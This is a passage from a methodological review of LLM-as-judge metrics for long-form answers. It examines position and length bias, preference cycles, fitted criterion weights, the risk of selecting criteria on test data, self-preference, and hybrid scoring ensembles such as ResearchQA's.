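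A newer model doesn't necessarily improve a metric that uses it for narrower tasks. When Hwang and colleagues reran ScholarQA-CS2 with six other model configurations, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, its overall agreement with the experts hardly changed.

### Answer order

Chen and colleagues measured position bias by swapping the answers and counting the pairs where a judge chose the same position both times. In creative writing, where human judges preferred one answer in every pair, their averaging gives half a point to each pair where the judge did this. The last column shows the accuracy on the remaining pairs, calculated by subtracting these half points.

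| Judge | Choice changes with order | Accuracy | Accuracy on other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 51.1% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 58.4% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 52.7% | 55% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 58.7% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 21.3% | 63.9% | 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 59.1% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 16.0% | 61.6% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 55.9% | 57% |

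DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.1 have similar accuracy for different reasons. DeepSeek's choice depended on the order of the two answers in most pairs, but it was usually right in the rest. GLM was much more consistent across orders, but its consistent choices were right less often than DeepSeek's. Kimi-K2.6 was the most consistent of all the judges, yet its accuracy was hardly better than guessing. Testing a judge's consistency therefore can't replace comparing its choices with human labels.

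Position bias also depends on the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three judges on pairs of short summaries and found almost no effect of position for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but a strong bias towards the second text for Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 908 pairs on which order affected Haiku's verdicts, it chose the second text in both orders on 794 and the first in both orders on only one. A developer who cautiously puts the new system second every time, on the common assumption that judges favour the first answer, could therefore be giving it an advantage.

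More recent models also sometimes change their verdict when the order of the answers is swapped. In *mimeo* (2026), a study of AI agents equipped with skills drawn from experts' public work, Claude Opus 5 gave the same verdict in both orders on 54% to 88% of pairs, and GPT-5.6 Terra Pro on 54% to 79%, depending on the experiment and the question. Both could declare ties, so 50% isn't the chance level. GPT-5.5 was more consistent in *CompareDR*, where the judge compared reports on one guideline at a time. On 20 of the tasks, it reversed its choice of winner in 6.3% of these comparisons, against 13.0% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

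Part of this variation probably comes from how close the paired answers are in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) tests small models, including GPT-5.4 mini and nano, on pairs of essays and other texts with known human scores. Most of the inconsistent verdicts occurred on pairs with similar scores, where even a small position effect can change the verdict. A judge's consistency on very unequal answers is therefore weak evidence of how consistently it will compare two versions of the same system.

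Jahan and colleagues used a weaker measure, the change in accuracy after swapping the order of the answers. GPT-4o gained 0.5 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 2.0 and Llama 4 Scout lost 1.7, all from starting accuracies between 68% and 69%. These small changes can hide many reversals, because verdicts that become wrong cancel out verdicts that become right.

### Length, style and type of question

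Jahan and colleagues checked whether the judges' errors favored longer answers. When GPT-4o disagreed with the human label, it chose the longer answer 248 times and the shorter one 171 times. The counts were 248 and 184 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 232 and 199 for Llama 4 Scout. The imbalance is too large to be chance for GPT-4o and Gemini, but not for Llama.

But these counts alone don't prove a bias. If people preferred the shorter answer in most pairs, even an unbiased judge would wrongly pick the longer answer more often than the shorter one, because there would be more pairs where it could make that mistake. It would be better to report separate error rates for pairs where people preferred the longer answer and pairs where they preferred the shorter one.

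Xian and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They collected human scores for 2,079 answers by seven language models to questions from three datasets, and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 score answers one at a time. On ANTIQUE, a set of open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, the judges' scores rose more steeply with length than the human scores did, and the judges rarely gave long answers low scores. In their opening summary, Xian and colleagues deny any significant length bias in LLM judges, but they conclude that the judges tend to favour longer answers, and the detailed results support that conclusion.

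But judges respond to more than length. *AISE-Bench* (2026) tests judges on 173 pairs of academic answers of similar length. On a measure where guessing scores 0.50, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.77, DeepSeek-V3.2 0.73 and Qwen3-235B 0.72.

The rarity of an answer's words can also affect an LLM judge's score. Xian and colleagues found no clear link between word rarity and human scores on ANTIQUE. GPT-4o generally followed the human pattern, but with more detailed scoring instructions it tended to give higher scores to answers with rarer words. On another dataset, more detailed instructions raised its correlation with human ratings from 0.42 to 0.55, so a prompt can improve a judge overall and still introduce a new bias.

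The judges also favoured their own answers. In one comparison, Gemini 2.0 gave its own answers a win rate of 46.8%, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave Gemini's answers about 26%. All three judges still ranked the competing models in the same order. Self-preference is a bigger problem when two systems are close in quality, or when a developer uses the same model to write and judge answers.

Finally, accuracy varies with the type of question. On ANTIQUE, all three judges agreed with people less than usual on questions that call for evidence or personal experience. They also tracked human ratings of informativeness slightly better than ratings of correctness, presumably because a missing detail is easier to notice than a false one. The evidence is limited for some types, since the 154 answers to experience questions come from only about 22 questions. Still, a judge validated on general "why" questions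 may not work equally well on medical or legal ones.

### Cyclic preferences

A judge's direct comparisons can contradict each other even when the order of the answers isn't swapped. The judge may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Jahan and colleagues found such cycles in 4.7% of their tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A judge that decided every comparison by coin toss would produce cycles in 25% of all sets of three answers. The figure would be 50% if the researchers excluded sets in which the first two verdicts already settle which answer is best or worst, and their examples suggest they excluded at least some of these.

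Preference cycles make a ranking depend on which pairs the judge compares. They cannot occur when the judge scores each answer separately and the higher score wins.

Most cycles probably come from the same close pairs that cause position bias. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, judges whose verdicts changed more often with the order of the answers also produced more cycles, with a correlation of 0.93 across judges. Judging each pair in both orders seems to remove most cycles. *CompareDR* averaged GPT-5.5's verdicts over the two orders and found strict cycles in only 34 of 11,305 sets of three reports compared on the same guideline (0.3%).

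## Scoring by criteria and choosing a subset of them

An LLM judge's overall verdict doesn't show which qualities decided it. With a metric that scores each criterion separately, a developer can see that a report won on coverage but lost on citations. Comparing these scores with human preferences still requires turning them into one choice per pair.

### From criterion scores to a preference

The simplest rule is to average the scores with equal weights, as ScholarQA-CS2 does with its four criteria, and choose the answer with the higher average. This needs no human labels, but some criteria can still influence the result more than others. If coverage varies by 40 points from one report to the next and relevance by only 5, differences in the average mostly reflect coverage.

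The weights can also be set in advance. An examiner might give ten points for the central issue in a legal question and two for the layout. In RACE, a language model sets the weights for each task.

With enough labelled pairs, researchers can instead fit the weights to human choices, usually by logistic regression on score differences. For criterion k, let dₖ be answer A's score minus answer B's, and let wₖ be the criterion's weight. Then

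s = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K

P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The best weights are those that make the human labels in the training pairs most probable. The metric then chooses A if s is positive and B if s is negative. If both answers score the same on a criterion, that criterion doesn't affect the choice, however large its weight.

Suppose two answers differ on only three criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. This example uses invented scores and the weights that Jahan and colleagues fitted.

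| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | Difference | Weight | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0.591 | −0.591 |
| Completeness | 5 | 4 | +1 | 0.407 | +0.407 |
| Relevance | 5 | 4 | +1 | −0.308 | −0.308 |

With equal weights, A wins 13 points to 12. With the fitted weights, s is −0.49, which gives A a 38% chance of being preferred, so the metric ranks B higher.

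All three rules add scores up, so many small merits can outweigh one fatal flaw. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of ways to grade legal answers, describes a Polish example in which an LLM graded three AI-written judgments from an exam for an appeals board. The LLM had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, and awarded 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had awarded 8 to 37 points and failed all three judgments for fundamental errors. A rubric can cap the total after such an error, but someone has to define the error beforehand, and nobody has tested whether a cap would have helped here.

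### Fitted weights on LFQA-HP-1M

Jahan and colleagues provide the clearest example of fitted weights for long-form answers. They split their sample of 5,074 pairs from LFQA-HP-1M into 70% for training, 15% for development and 15% for testing. Most of the pairs have labels from forum scores. Various tools scored every answer on nine criteria.

| Criterion | How it is scored | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
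| Coherence | LLM prompt | 0.591 |
| Completeness | LLM prompt | 0.407 |
| Conciseness | Lexical density | 0.175 |
| Use of examples | LLM prompt, yes or no | 0.121 |
| Fluency | LLM prompt | 0.092 |
| Factuality | LLM-based check of individual claims | 0.052 |
| Specificity | Small trained classifier | 0.042 |
| Grammar | Grammar checker | −0.038 |
| Relevance | LLM prompt | −0.308 |

The resulting linear model matched 68.3% of the human labels in the test set, the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama 4 Scout matched 68.4% and GPT-4o matched 69.4%. When Jahan and colleagues added definitions of the nine criteria to GPT-4o's prompt, it matched 69.8%. A small language model fine-tuned on the training pairs matched 66.4%.

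A weighted sum of nine scores thus did about as well as an LLM reading both answers. However, the linear model was fitted to around 3,550 labels of the same kind as those in the test, while the judges were given none. Most of the linear model's scores, including the two with the largest weights, also come from language models, so it can't replace them. All the judges are now old, and a stronger one might do better.

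The number of test pairs is unclear, which makes it hard to tell whether a one-point gap is meaningful. A 15% share would be 761 pairs, but Jahan and colleagues mention a test set of 1,416 in another experiment, and their counts of the judges' errors imply roughly 1,370, which is closer to the size of the development and test sets combined. The comparison also omits the baseline of always choosing the longer answer, which scored within a point of the best metric on the expert labels from 2023.

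Jahan and colleagues say that their linear model, unlike LLM judges, is free of position and length bias. It has no obvious source of position bias, because the tools score each answer alone. But it could still have length bias, because if the LLM that scores completeness scores long answers too high, that error carries over to the linear model. Jahan and colleagues report how the judges' errors relate to length, but not how the linear model's errors do.

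The weights describe the scores, which only approximate the qualities they are named after. Lexical density, for example, is the share of words that carry content, and a padded 2,000-word answer can have the same density as a concise one of 200 words. A noisy score also gets a smaller weight than the quality deserves. Factuality may therefore have a low weight because the claim checker made mistakes or because forum voters couldn't spot false statements, even if they care about truth.

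The size of a weight also depends on the scale of its criterion. Use of examples is scored 0 or 1, while coherence is scored from 1 to 5. If the regression used these scales directly, moving from the lowest to the highest coherence score changes s by 2.36, and adding an example changes it by 0.12.

### Why relevance can have a negative weight

A regression weight measures what a criterion adds once all the others are known, so the weight of −0.308 for relevance does not show that people prefer irrelevant answers. Two answers with the same scores for coherence and completeness are similar in most respects that matter, and any remaining difference in their relevance scores may reflect something other than relevance.

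A shared scoring error can give relevance a negative weight even if people value it. Let q be the real difference in quality between two answers, and let h be an error that affects several scores, perhaps because the LLM scores a confident tone more highly. Suppose the difference in coherence scores is q + h and the difference in relevance scores is q/2 + h. Subtracting relevance from coherence removes the error and leaves q/2, which always has the right sign. The best formula therefore gives relevance a negative weight, even though answers with higher relevance scores are better on average.

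For instance, suppose A is better by 2 points but the shared error favours B by 3. The coherence difference is −1 and the relevance difference is −2, so both scores wrongly rank B higher. Subtracting the relevance difference from the coherence difference gives +1, which correctly ranks A higher. This mechanism is plausible for LFQA-HP-1M because the same method produced the scores for coherence, relevance, completeness and fluency.

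Jahan and colleagues offer two explanations. First, verbose answers may score high on relevance without being preferred. This is possible, and relevance would then again be a proxy for something else, in this case verbosity. Second, the two answers in a pair may hardly differ in relevance or grammar. This could explain the tiny weight for grammar. It would also mean that the data barely constrain the weight for relevance, so its negative sign could be due to chance.

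Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by reporting how often each criterion alone picks the preferred answer, and by refitting the model on random resamples of the pairs to see whether the sign of each weight is stable. If relevance does well alone but has a stable negative weight alongside the other criteria, it overlaps with them. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in *Support Vector Rubrics* by allowing no negative weights. Their model can't use one criterion to correct the errors of another, but its weights are easier to explain because a high score never counts against an answer.

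### Four criteria for research reports

ScholarQA-CS2 has no fitted weights, so its results show how well a plain average works. The table compares the metric's scores with the experts' overall preferences in all three settings. In the two smaller settings, experts also rated the answers on each criterion, and the table shows how well the metric's score for each criterion agrees with those ratings. Hwang and colleagues call the coverage score "answer recall".

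| Metric's score | 600 pairs, preference | Near-experts, preference | Near-experts, own rating | Deep experts, preference | Deep experts, own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all four | 51.6% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Coverage | 47.3% | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | 34.5% | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 42.3% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
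| Citation recall | 41.9% | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

On the 600 pairs, the average scored 51.6% and the best single criterion scored 47.3%. Hwang and colleagues infer that the criteria capture different aspects of quality and make up for each other's weaknesses. That may be partly true, but an average of four scores also ties less often than a single score, which probably explains some of the gain under strict matching.

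The average has a much smaller lead on Kendall's tau-b, which is less affected by this. In a repeat run with the same judge model, tau-b was 0.22 for the average and 0.20 for citation precision alone, while their agreement rates were 51.8% and 40.5%. Across the five other model configurations for which Hwang and colleagues report tau-b, the average led the better of the two citation scores by 0.01 to 0.06. Most of what the metric captures about preferences could therefore come from citations.

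The near-expert and deep-expert results seem to support the coverage score. It matched the experts' overall preferences on about 25% of pairs but their ratings of coverage on about 60%. An expert can find one report more complete and still prefer the other, so overall preference is a poor test of whether a coverage score measures coverage. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend validating single criteria by asking people about each one in the same terms as the judge's instructions.

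The increase from 25% to 60% probably overstates this effect. The small settings have only 60 and 75 pairs, and coverage matched 47.3% of preferences in the large one, a difference too big to be chance. The tie threshold may be a cause, because experts rated coverage on a five-point scale, which produces many ties, and a threshold chosen to match them would make the metric tie too often against preferences. Tau-b rose from 0.00 to 0.49 for the near-experts, so ties can't explain everything there. For the deep experts, it rose only from 0.09 to 0.21.

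To compare an LLM judge with experts on citations, both have to check the same claims. Originally, the experts chose which claims to check, and the judge often chose others. In a follow-up where both checked the same claims, agreement was 75% for citation precision and 69% for citation recall. When they disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient.

### The trap in choosing a subset

Relevance seems to contribute little in ScholarQA-CS2, because its tau-b was close to zero with every judge model. In an equal-weight average, such a criterion adds noise, and each criterion also costs money to score. Dropping relevance and recalculating the agreement on the same 600 pairs would give a higher figure, but that figure could be inflated because those pairs were also used to decide which criterion to drop.

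Using the same human labels to choose the subset and to test the metric inflates the metric's score, and the effect is large when there are many candidates. Nine criteria give 2⁹ − 1 = 511 non-empty subsets. If someone tries them all on 100 pairs and keeps the best, part of that subset's score is due to luck.

A rough calculation shows how much. Assume that all 511 subsets are equally accurate, that people must choose a winner, and that any two subsets make different choices on a share d of the n pairs. On each of those pairs, one subset is right and the other wrong, with equal chances. The difference between their measured accuracies then has a standard deviation of √(d/n), and each subset's own share of this noise is √(d/(2n)). The largest of 511 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the best subset looks better than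 it is by about

3.04 × √(d/(2n))

| Labelled pairs | Subsets differ on 5% of pairs | On 10% | On 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 points | 6.8 points | 9.6 points |
| 500 | 2.1 points | 3.0 points | 4.3 points |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |

With 100 pairs and 10% disagreement, a metric whose true accuracy is 65% would appear to be about 72% accurate. In practice, some subsets are nearly identical and others are clearly worse, so there are effectively fewer to choose from and the overestimate is usually smaller. The table is still a useful warning, because a paper's main result is often an improvement of this size.

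Comparing fewer candidates reduces the expected excess. With only the full set and the nine versions that each omit one criterion, there are ten candidates, and the factor is 1.54 instead of 3.04. For 100 pairs and 10% disagreement, the expected excess is then 3.4 points. Tuning weights, prompts and tie thresholds on the test pairs has the same effect as choosing criteria on them, even when nobody counts the versions tried.

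### Selecting on one set and reporting on another

Researchers can avoid overstating a metric's agreement with human preferences by dividing the labelled pairs before looking at any results. They choose the criteria, weights and thresholds on one part, then run the finished metric once on the held-out pairs and report its agreement there. The chosen subset of criteria does well on the selection pairs partly by chance, and that advantage doesn't carry over to the held-out pairs.

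All pairs from the same question should go into the same part of the split. Otherwise a metric could learn, for example, that experts liked a particular report on protein folding and use that preference when the report appears in a held-out pair. If individual experts' tastes might also affect the results, the best test uses labels from experts who contributed none to the selection set.

In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) follow this design with criteria for chatbot answers. For each of 1,000 pairs, a language model lists 5 to 15 criteria on which the answers differ. A program merges similar criteria and keeps 20, favouring those that came up often. But a common criterion may not predict preferences. Many pairs differ in brevity, for example, but people may prefer the shorter answer only half the time. A second version therefore keeps only criteria on which the preferred answer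 usually scores higher.

Roy and colleagues then tested both versions on 3,000 other pairs. Average accuracy across four datasets, three judge models and two prompts rose from 65.0% with the frequent criteria to 68.6% with the selected ones. In a separate analysis that treated the individual results more equally, the gain was 2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.6.

The gain is real, since the test pairs were new. But five earlier methods of producing criteria reached between 67.5% and 68.7% on the same test, so selection mainly made up for a poor starting set. With the smallest judge model, even the selected criteria did worse than no criteria. The labels in UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets, come from an AI model, not from people.

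If labelled pairs are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. Researchers divide the pairs into, for example, five groups, develop the metric on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test set once. The selected criteria may differ between rounds, so the average result evaluates the selection method rather than any one subset.

The criteria have to be selected again in each fold, using only that fold's training pairs. If they are chosen on all the pairs and only the weights are cross-validated, the criteria are still tested on pairs that helped select them. Roy and colleagues also fitted logistic-regression weights to criterion scores, with five-fold cross-validation on 1,000 pairs, and their selected criteria reached 68.5% against 66.5% for the frequent ones. If the same 1,000 pairs had guided the selection, this comparison is biased towards the selected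 criteria.

The same analysis gives little reason to collect long lists of criteria. A method that produced about six on average reached 69.5%, while one that produced 26 reached 65.7%.

### Comparing answers criterion by criterion

Most criteria-based metrics are pointwise. The alternative is to show the LLM both answers and ask which is better on one criterion at a time.

*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on human preferences between computer programs, so the results may not hold for long-form answers. A language model wrote the criteria for each task, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B was the judge throughout. Human raters could declare ties.

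| Method | Accuracy on 3,785 pairs |
|---|---|
| Overall verdict, no criteria | 60.4% |
| Pointwise criteria | 55.0% |
| Pairwise criteria | 61.8% |
| Overall verdict with guidance on human preferences | 64.4% |
| Full method, pairwise criteria with guidance | 66.3% |

Pointwise scoring was 5.4 points worse than using no criteria, and pairwise scoring was 1.4 points better. However, the two versions also seem to differ in how they reach a final decision. The pointwise version uses a weighted sum, while the pairwise version has a final judge who sees both answers again along with the verdicts on each criterion. Some of the 6.8-point gap may come from this second look at the answers.

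In the full method, when two programs tie on a criterion, the LLM splits it into narrower ones and compares the programs again on those. It then judges each criterion with the programs in reverse order and discards any verdict that changes. The guidance is a written summary of how human choices differed from the judge's on a separate training set. For example, it describes qualities the judge tended to overlook.

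This guidance accounts for most of the improvement, raising the plain judge's accuracy by 4.0 points without any criteria. The rest of the method added 1.9. Li and colleagues measured each component on the same pairs as the final result, so choosing among versions may have raised the 66.3% slightly, but with a handful of versions and 3,785 pairs the effect should be less than a point.

Pointwise criteria probably do badly because they often fail to distinguish the answers. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) recruited 51 lawyers to evaluate answers to 30 legal tasks. A language model wrote the answers, following prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate work. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs without one.

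The lawyers preferred the answer from the higher level in 66.9% of direct comparisons. They gave it the higher rubric score in only 54.2%, with half credit for ties. Rubric scoring took a median of 4.7 minutes, against 1.9 for direct comparison. When Yang and colleagues compared the scores for individual criteria, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Direct comparison also did better than rubric scoring for all eight LLM graders they tested.

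But the better answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues reversed the difference in length in 300 more pairs, had lawyers compare them, and estimated that about 66% of direct comparison's advantage over chance was associated with length. If that holds for all the pairs, direct comparison's 66.9% would fall to about 56%, close to the rubric's 54.2%. Some of the rubric's advantage over chance may also come from length. In law, a longer answer may well be better because it deals with more exceptions, so the correction could be too large.

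A separate problem for GPT-5.4 was that the rubrics subtract points for faults such as irrelevant material, and in its scoring these deductions cancelled out the extra points that better answers earned. Ignoring the deductions greatly improved GPT-5.4's rankings but hardly changed the lawyers'. A rubric that works for people may therefore need different items for an LLM. Yang and colleagues discovered this on the answers they were testing, so the rubric without deductions still needs to be tested on new tasks.

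Other comparisons found smaller differences between pointwise and pairwise criteria. When Sun and colleagues replaced pairwise judgments with separate scores, accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 79.7%. Nagl describes a study of four US law-school exams in which using the professor's rubric to compare answers in pairs worked no better than using it to score each answer separately. The quality of the criteria seems to matter more than whether they are applied to single answers or to pairs.

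*CompareDR* is the closest test on long-form answers. It used GPT-5.5 to compare reports one guideline at a time. This approach outperformed the pointwise methods, but that may be partly because GPT-5.5 is a newer model.

Comparing answers in pairs on each criterion takes many judgments when there are many systems. With ten systems, a judge makes 10 evaluations per question if it scores each answer alone and 45 if it compares every pair. With six criteria, scoring alone takes 60 judgments per question, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 540. Nagl also points out that a student can't tell from a position in a ranking whether an answer was good enough to pass. Similarly, a developer can't tell from a ranking whether a report's citations are acceptable, only whether they are better than a competitor's.

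### Generated and human-written criteria

Writing a good rubric can take a lot of expert time, about three hours per question for a Chinese legal benchmark that Nagl cites. Most benchmarks for long-form answers therefore have a language model write at least part of the rubric.

Some of the strongest evidence against this shortcut comes from RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs of chatbot answers on which superficial features often mislead judges. Sun and colleagues found that the judge GPT-OSS-120B was 55.2% accurate without criteria, 59.0% accurate with criteria it wrote itself, and 83.1% accurate with human-written criteria.

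The researchers think this is because language models describe what makes any answer good, such as clarity and completeness, which two competent answers will both have. Human experts name the detail that separates the answers, such as whether a necessary safety warning is present.

Their own method tries to learn such criteria from preferences. A language model reads answer pairs from a training set of about 36,600 and proposes criteria that would distinguish the preferred answer from the other. A small neural network learns which criteria suit which prompts, and each criterion has a global weight for how much it matters. The method then adds new criteria for pairs that the current ones get wrong or barely right. For a new prompt, the network picks six criteria from a collection of about 1,000 before the judge sees any answer.

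This method reached 82.8% accuracy on RubricBench, almost the same as the human-written criteria. With the same six criteria but equal weights, accuracy fell to 64.3%, so one or two criteria with large weights must often have outweighed the rest. The collection also worked with four judge models not used to build it, with accuracies between 77.4% and 82.4%.

The learned and human-written criteria were equally accurate overall but gave different results on 27% of the pairs, and each set was right on about half of these. In one case, the learned criteria favoured an answer that gave advice in neat bullet points, although the user had asked for a rewritten text and only the other answer supplied one.

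These gains may not carry over to ordinary pairs. Across three more general benchmarks, the judge scored 87.2% on average with the learned criteria, 87.0% without criteria, and 78.5% with criteria it wrote itself. Chen and colleagues likewise found that rubrics helped on some sets of long texts and did harm on others. A developer should therefore also test the judge without criteria on the same held-out pairs.

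Expert criteria don't always help either. Nagl describes a study of German law exams in which GPT-5 was given a sample solution and the examiners' marking scheme. Its agreement with human grades, on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. The same materials lowered GPT-5.1's agreement. The exams are also a favourable case for expert criteria, because the human graders were applying much the same scheme, whereas readers who state a preference can apply their own.

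### Self-preference in criterion scores

A yes-or-no question leaves less room for taste, so specific criteria might stop a judge from favouring answers by its own model. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 models as both writers and judges. They began with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas", and with computer programs that either pass or fail a test.

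Their measure uses only criteria that an answer fails. They divide the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own model's answers by the rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but most of these could be due to chance. On the programming tests, most judges showed a clear bias, and GPT-5 had a ratio of 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge there, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so a very high ratio can result from a small number of errors.

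Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two answers directly. This favours pointwise criteria, but developers have to weigh it against the better accuracy of pairwise ones.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, self-preference bias changed total scores. Compared with how they scored other models, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100 and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. The correct verdicts were unknown, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judges as the reference. They describe a clear pattern of self-preference, but five of the 12 models rated themselves lower than expected, so the bias seems to be large in a few models rather than general.

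Self-preference was stronger for criteria that subtract points and for topics such as communication than for criteria about accuracy. Using the majority verdict of several judges from different companies and dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed each reduced the bias without removing it.

A bonus of 4 or 5 points is enough to change which of two similar reports scores higher. Pombal and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, but anyone with human preference data can check. If the metric's errors favour answers by the judge's own model more often than they disfavour them, and a judge from another company doesn't show the same imbalance on the same pairs, self-preference is the likely cause.

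## Hybrid metrics: criteria combined with an overall verdict

Hybrid metrics combine criterion scores with an overall verdict. Criterion scores often tie, and they leave out anything the rubric doesn't cover. An overall verdict can take everything into account, but it may change with the order of the answers. A judge that only has the criteria in its prompt is not a hybrid in this sense, because it still returns one verdict and nobody can tell how much the criteria affected it.

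Developers combine the two in three main ways:

- Addition: each verdict is worth a fixed number of points, which the metric adds to the criterion scores.
- Fallback: the metric relies on one method and turns to the other only when the result is a tie or contradicts itself.
- Training: human labels determine how much each part counts.

How a metric combines coverage with the verdict can change which answer it chooses. In the earlier example, answer A has 20 coverage points and answer B has 25, but the judge prefers A in both orders. A metric that uses the verdict first and falls back on coverage chooses A, while one that uses coverage first and falls back on the verdict chooses B. If the metric adds the two, the result depends on how many points it gives the verdict.

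### The ResearchQA ensemble

Yifei and colleagues add points for the judge's verdicts to each answer's coverage score. Each verdict is worth 4 points, as much as one fully covered rubric item, so an answer the judge prefers in both orders gets 8 points. Coverage can overturn a consistent verdict only if the other answer's coverage score is more than 8 points higher. The invented scores below are for an eight-item rubric, which has a maximum coverage score of 32.

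| Judge's verdicts | Coverage of A | Coverage of B | Total for A | Total for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in both orders | 19 | 26 | 27 | 26 | A |
| A in both orders | 18 | 26 | 26 | 26 | Tie |
| A in both orders | 17 | 26 | 25 | 26 | B |
| A once, tie once | 20 | 25 | 24 | 25 | B |
| A once, B once | 20 | 21 | 24 | 25 | B |

A 9-point lead is large, at 28% of the maximum. Average coverage ranges from 53% to 75% among the 18 systems that Yifei and colleagues ranked, so even the best and worst systems differ by less than 28 points on average. Differences within individual pairs vary more, but coverage probably serves mainly to break ties when the judge's verdicts on a pair are inconsistent.

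A verdict is always worth 4 points, so it counts for less relative to coverage as the rubric gets longer. With two items, coverage can force a tie but never overturn a consistent verdict. To overturn one with four items, coverage needs a lead of 56% of the maximum, and with 25 items only 9%. Anyone who uses the formula with a longer rubric should therefore increase the value of a verdict too.

### How well the ensemble agreed with experts

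The 31 PhD-level annotators compared answers from two systems that retrieve research papers before writing, one built on GPT-4.1 mini and the other on Gemini 2.5 Flash. When several annotators judged the same pair, Yifei and colleagues used the most common label. They calculated accuracy only on pairs with a clear winner, excluding ties, pairs where both answers were bad, and even splits.

GPT-4.1 mini matched the annotators' labels on 71.3% of pairs when it judged directly and on 74.4% as part of the ensemble. The ensemble closed about a quarter of the gap between 71.3% and the annotators' 84% agreement with each other.

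It also improved on direct judging for the other two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Prometheus 2, an open model trained to evaluate text. With the best rubrics, Prometheus 2 did as well as Claude Sonnet 4 did when judging directly. Prometheus 2's coverage ratings were the least reliable of the three, correlating at 0.48 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.63 for each of the other models. GPT-4.1 mini rated 26% of items as completely covered, while the experts rated only 12% that way. Such extreme ratings probably widen the differences in coverage between answers, so that coverage overturns more verdicts than it would with the experts' ratings.

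The researchers compared three kinds of rubrics: one that a language model wrote from a survey article, one that it wrote from the question alone, and a merged version that kept the eight most important items from both. The merged rubrics gave the largest gain for most judges. They improved accuracy in seven of the eight fields and were the best of the three kinds in five fields. Rubrics written from the question alone had the highest share of faulty items (11%), including some that required papers that don't exist.

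Yifei and colleagues also varied the number of rubric items. A longer rubric covers more content and also carries more weight relative to the overall verdict, so if short and long rubrics give different results, we can't tell which change mattered.

A bigger concern is that GPT-4.1 mini wrote the rubrics, produced one of the two sets of answers, and was the most accurate judge. Self-preference could affect both the verdict and the coverage ratings. The accuracy of always choosing Gemini's answer would be a useful baseline.

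According to the paper's appendix, natural language processing had 68 pairs with a clear winner, and each of the other seven fields had fewer. The total is therefore below 540, and probably well below, since three fields had only one annotator each. On 68 pairs, a gain of 3.1 points is about two pairs. Whether a gain of that size is reliable depends on the total and on how often the two metrics choose differently. The improvement in seven of eight fields is weak further evidence, because one or two pairs can decide the result in a small field.

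### The partial-credit rule

The direct judge often fails to pick one answer, while the ensemble nearly always does, so the comparison between them depends on how the researchers score undecided cases. Yifei and colleagues give the direct judge half credit if its verdicts conflict when the order of the answers is swapped, and 75% credit if it is right in one order and declares a tie in the other. The ensemble gets half credit if its totals for the two answers are equal.

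This is mostly fair. Half credit is what a coin toss would earn on average, so the ensemble gains from resolving a conflict only if coverage picks the right answer more than half the time. If the judge's verdicts conflict on a share f of pairs, and the ensemble is right on a share a of those, its gain is

f × (a − 0.5)

For example, if the direct judge's verdicts conflict on 20% of pairs and coverage is 65% accurate on those pairs, the ensemble gains 3 points. That is almost all of the published improvement, yet coverage would not have overturned any consistent verdict. If conflicts counted as errors instead, the direct judge's accuracy would fall to about 61% and the same ensemble would appear 13 points better.

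The rule lists no credit for a judge that picks the wrong response in one order and declares a tie in the other, though a symmetrical rule would give 25%. If the direct judge received nothing for such pairs, the comparison slightly favours the ensemble. The effect should be small, because a judge asked which response is better will rarely declare a tie.

### Fallback designs

In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) score answers separately only as a fallback. M-Prometheus-14B, another open model trained as a judge, first compares two answers in both orders. If the verdicts agree, the result stands. If they conflict, the model scores each answer separately with the same rubric. The higher score wins, and equal scores count as a tie.

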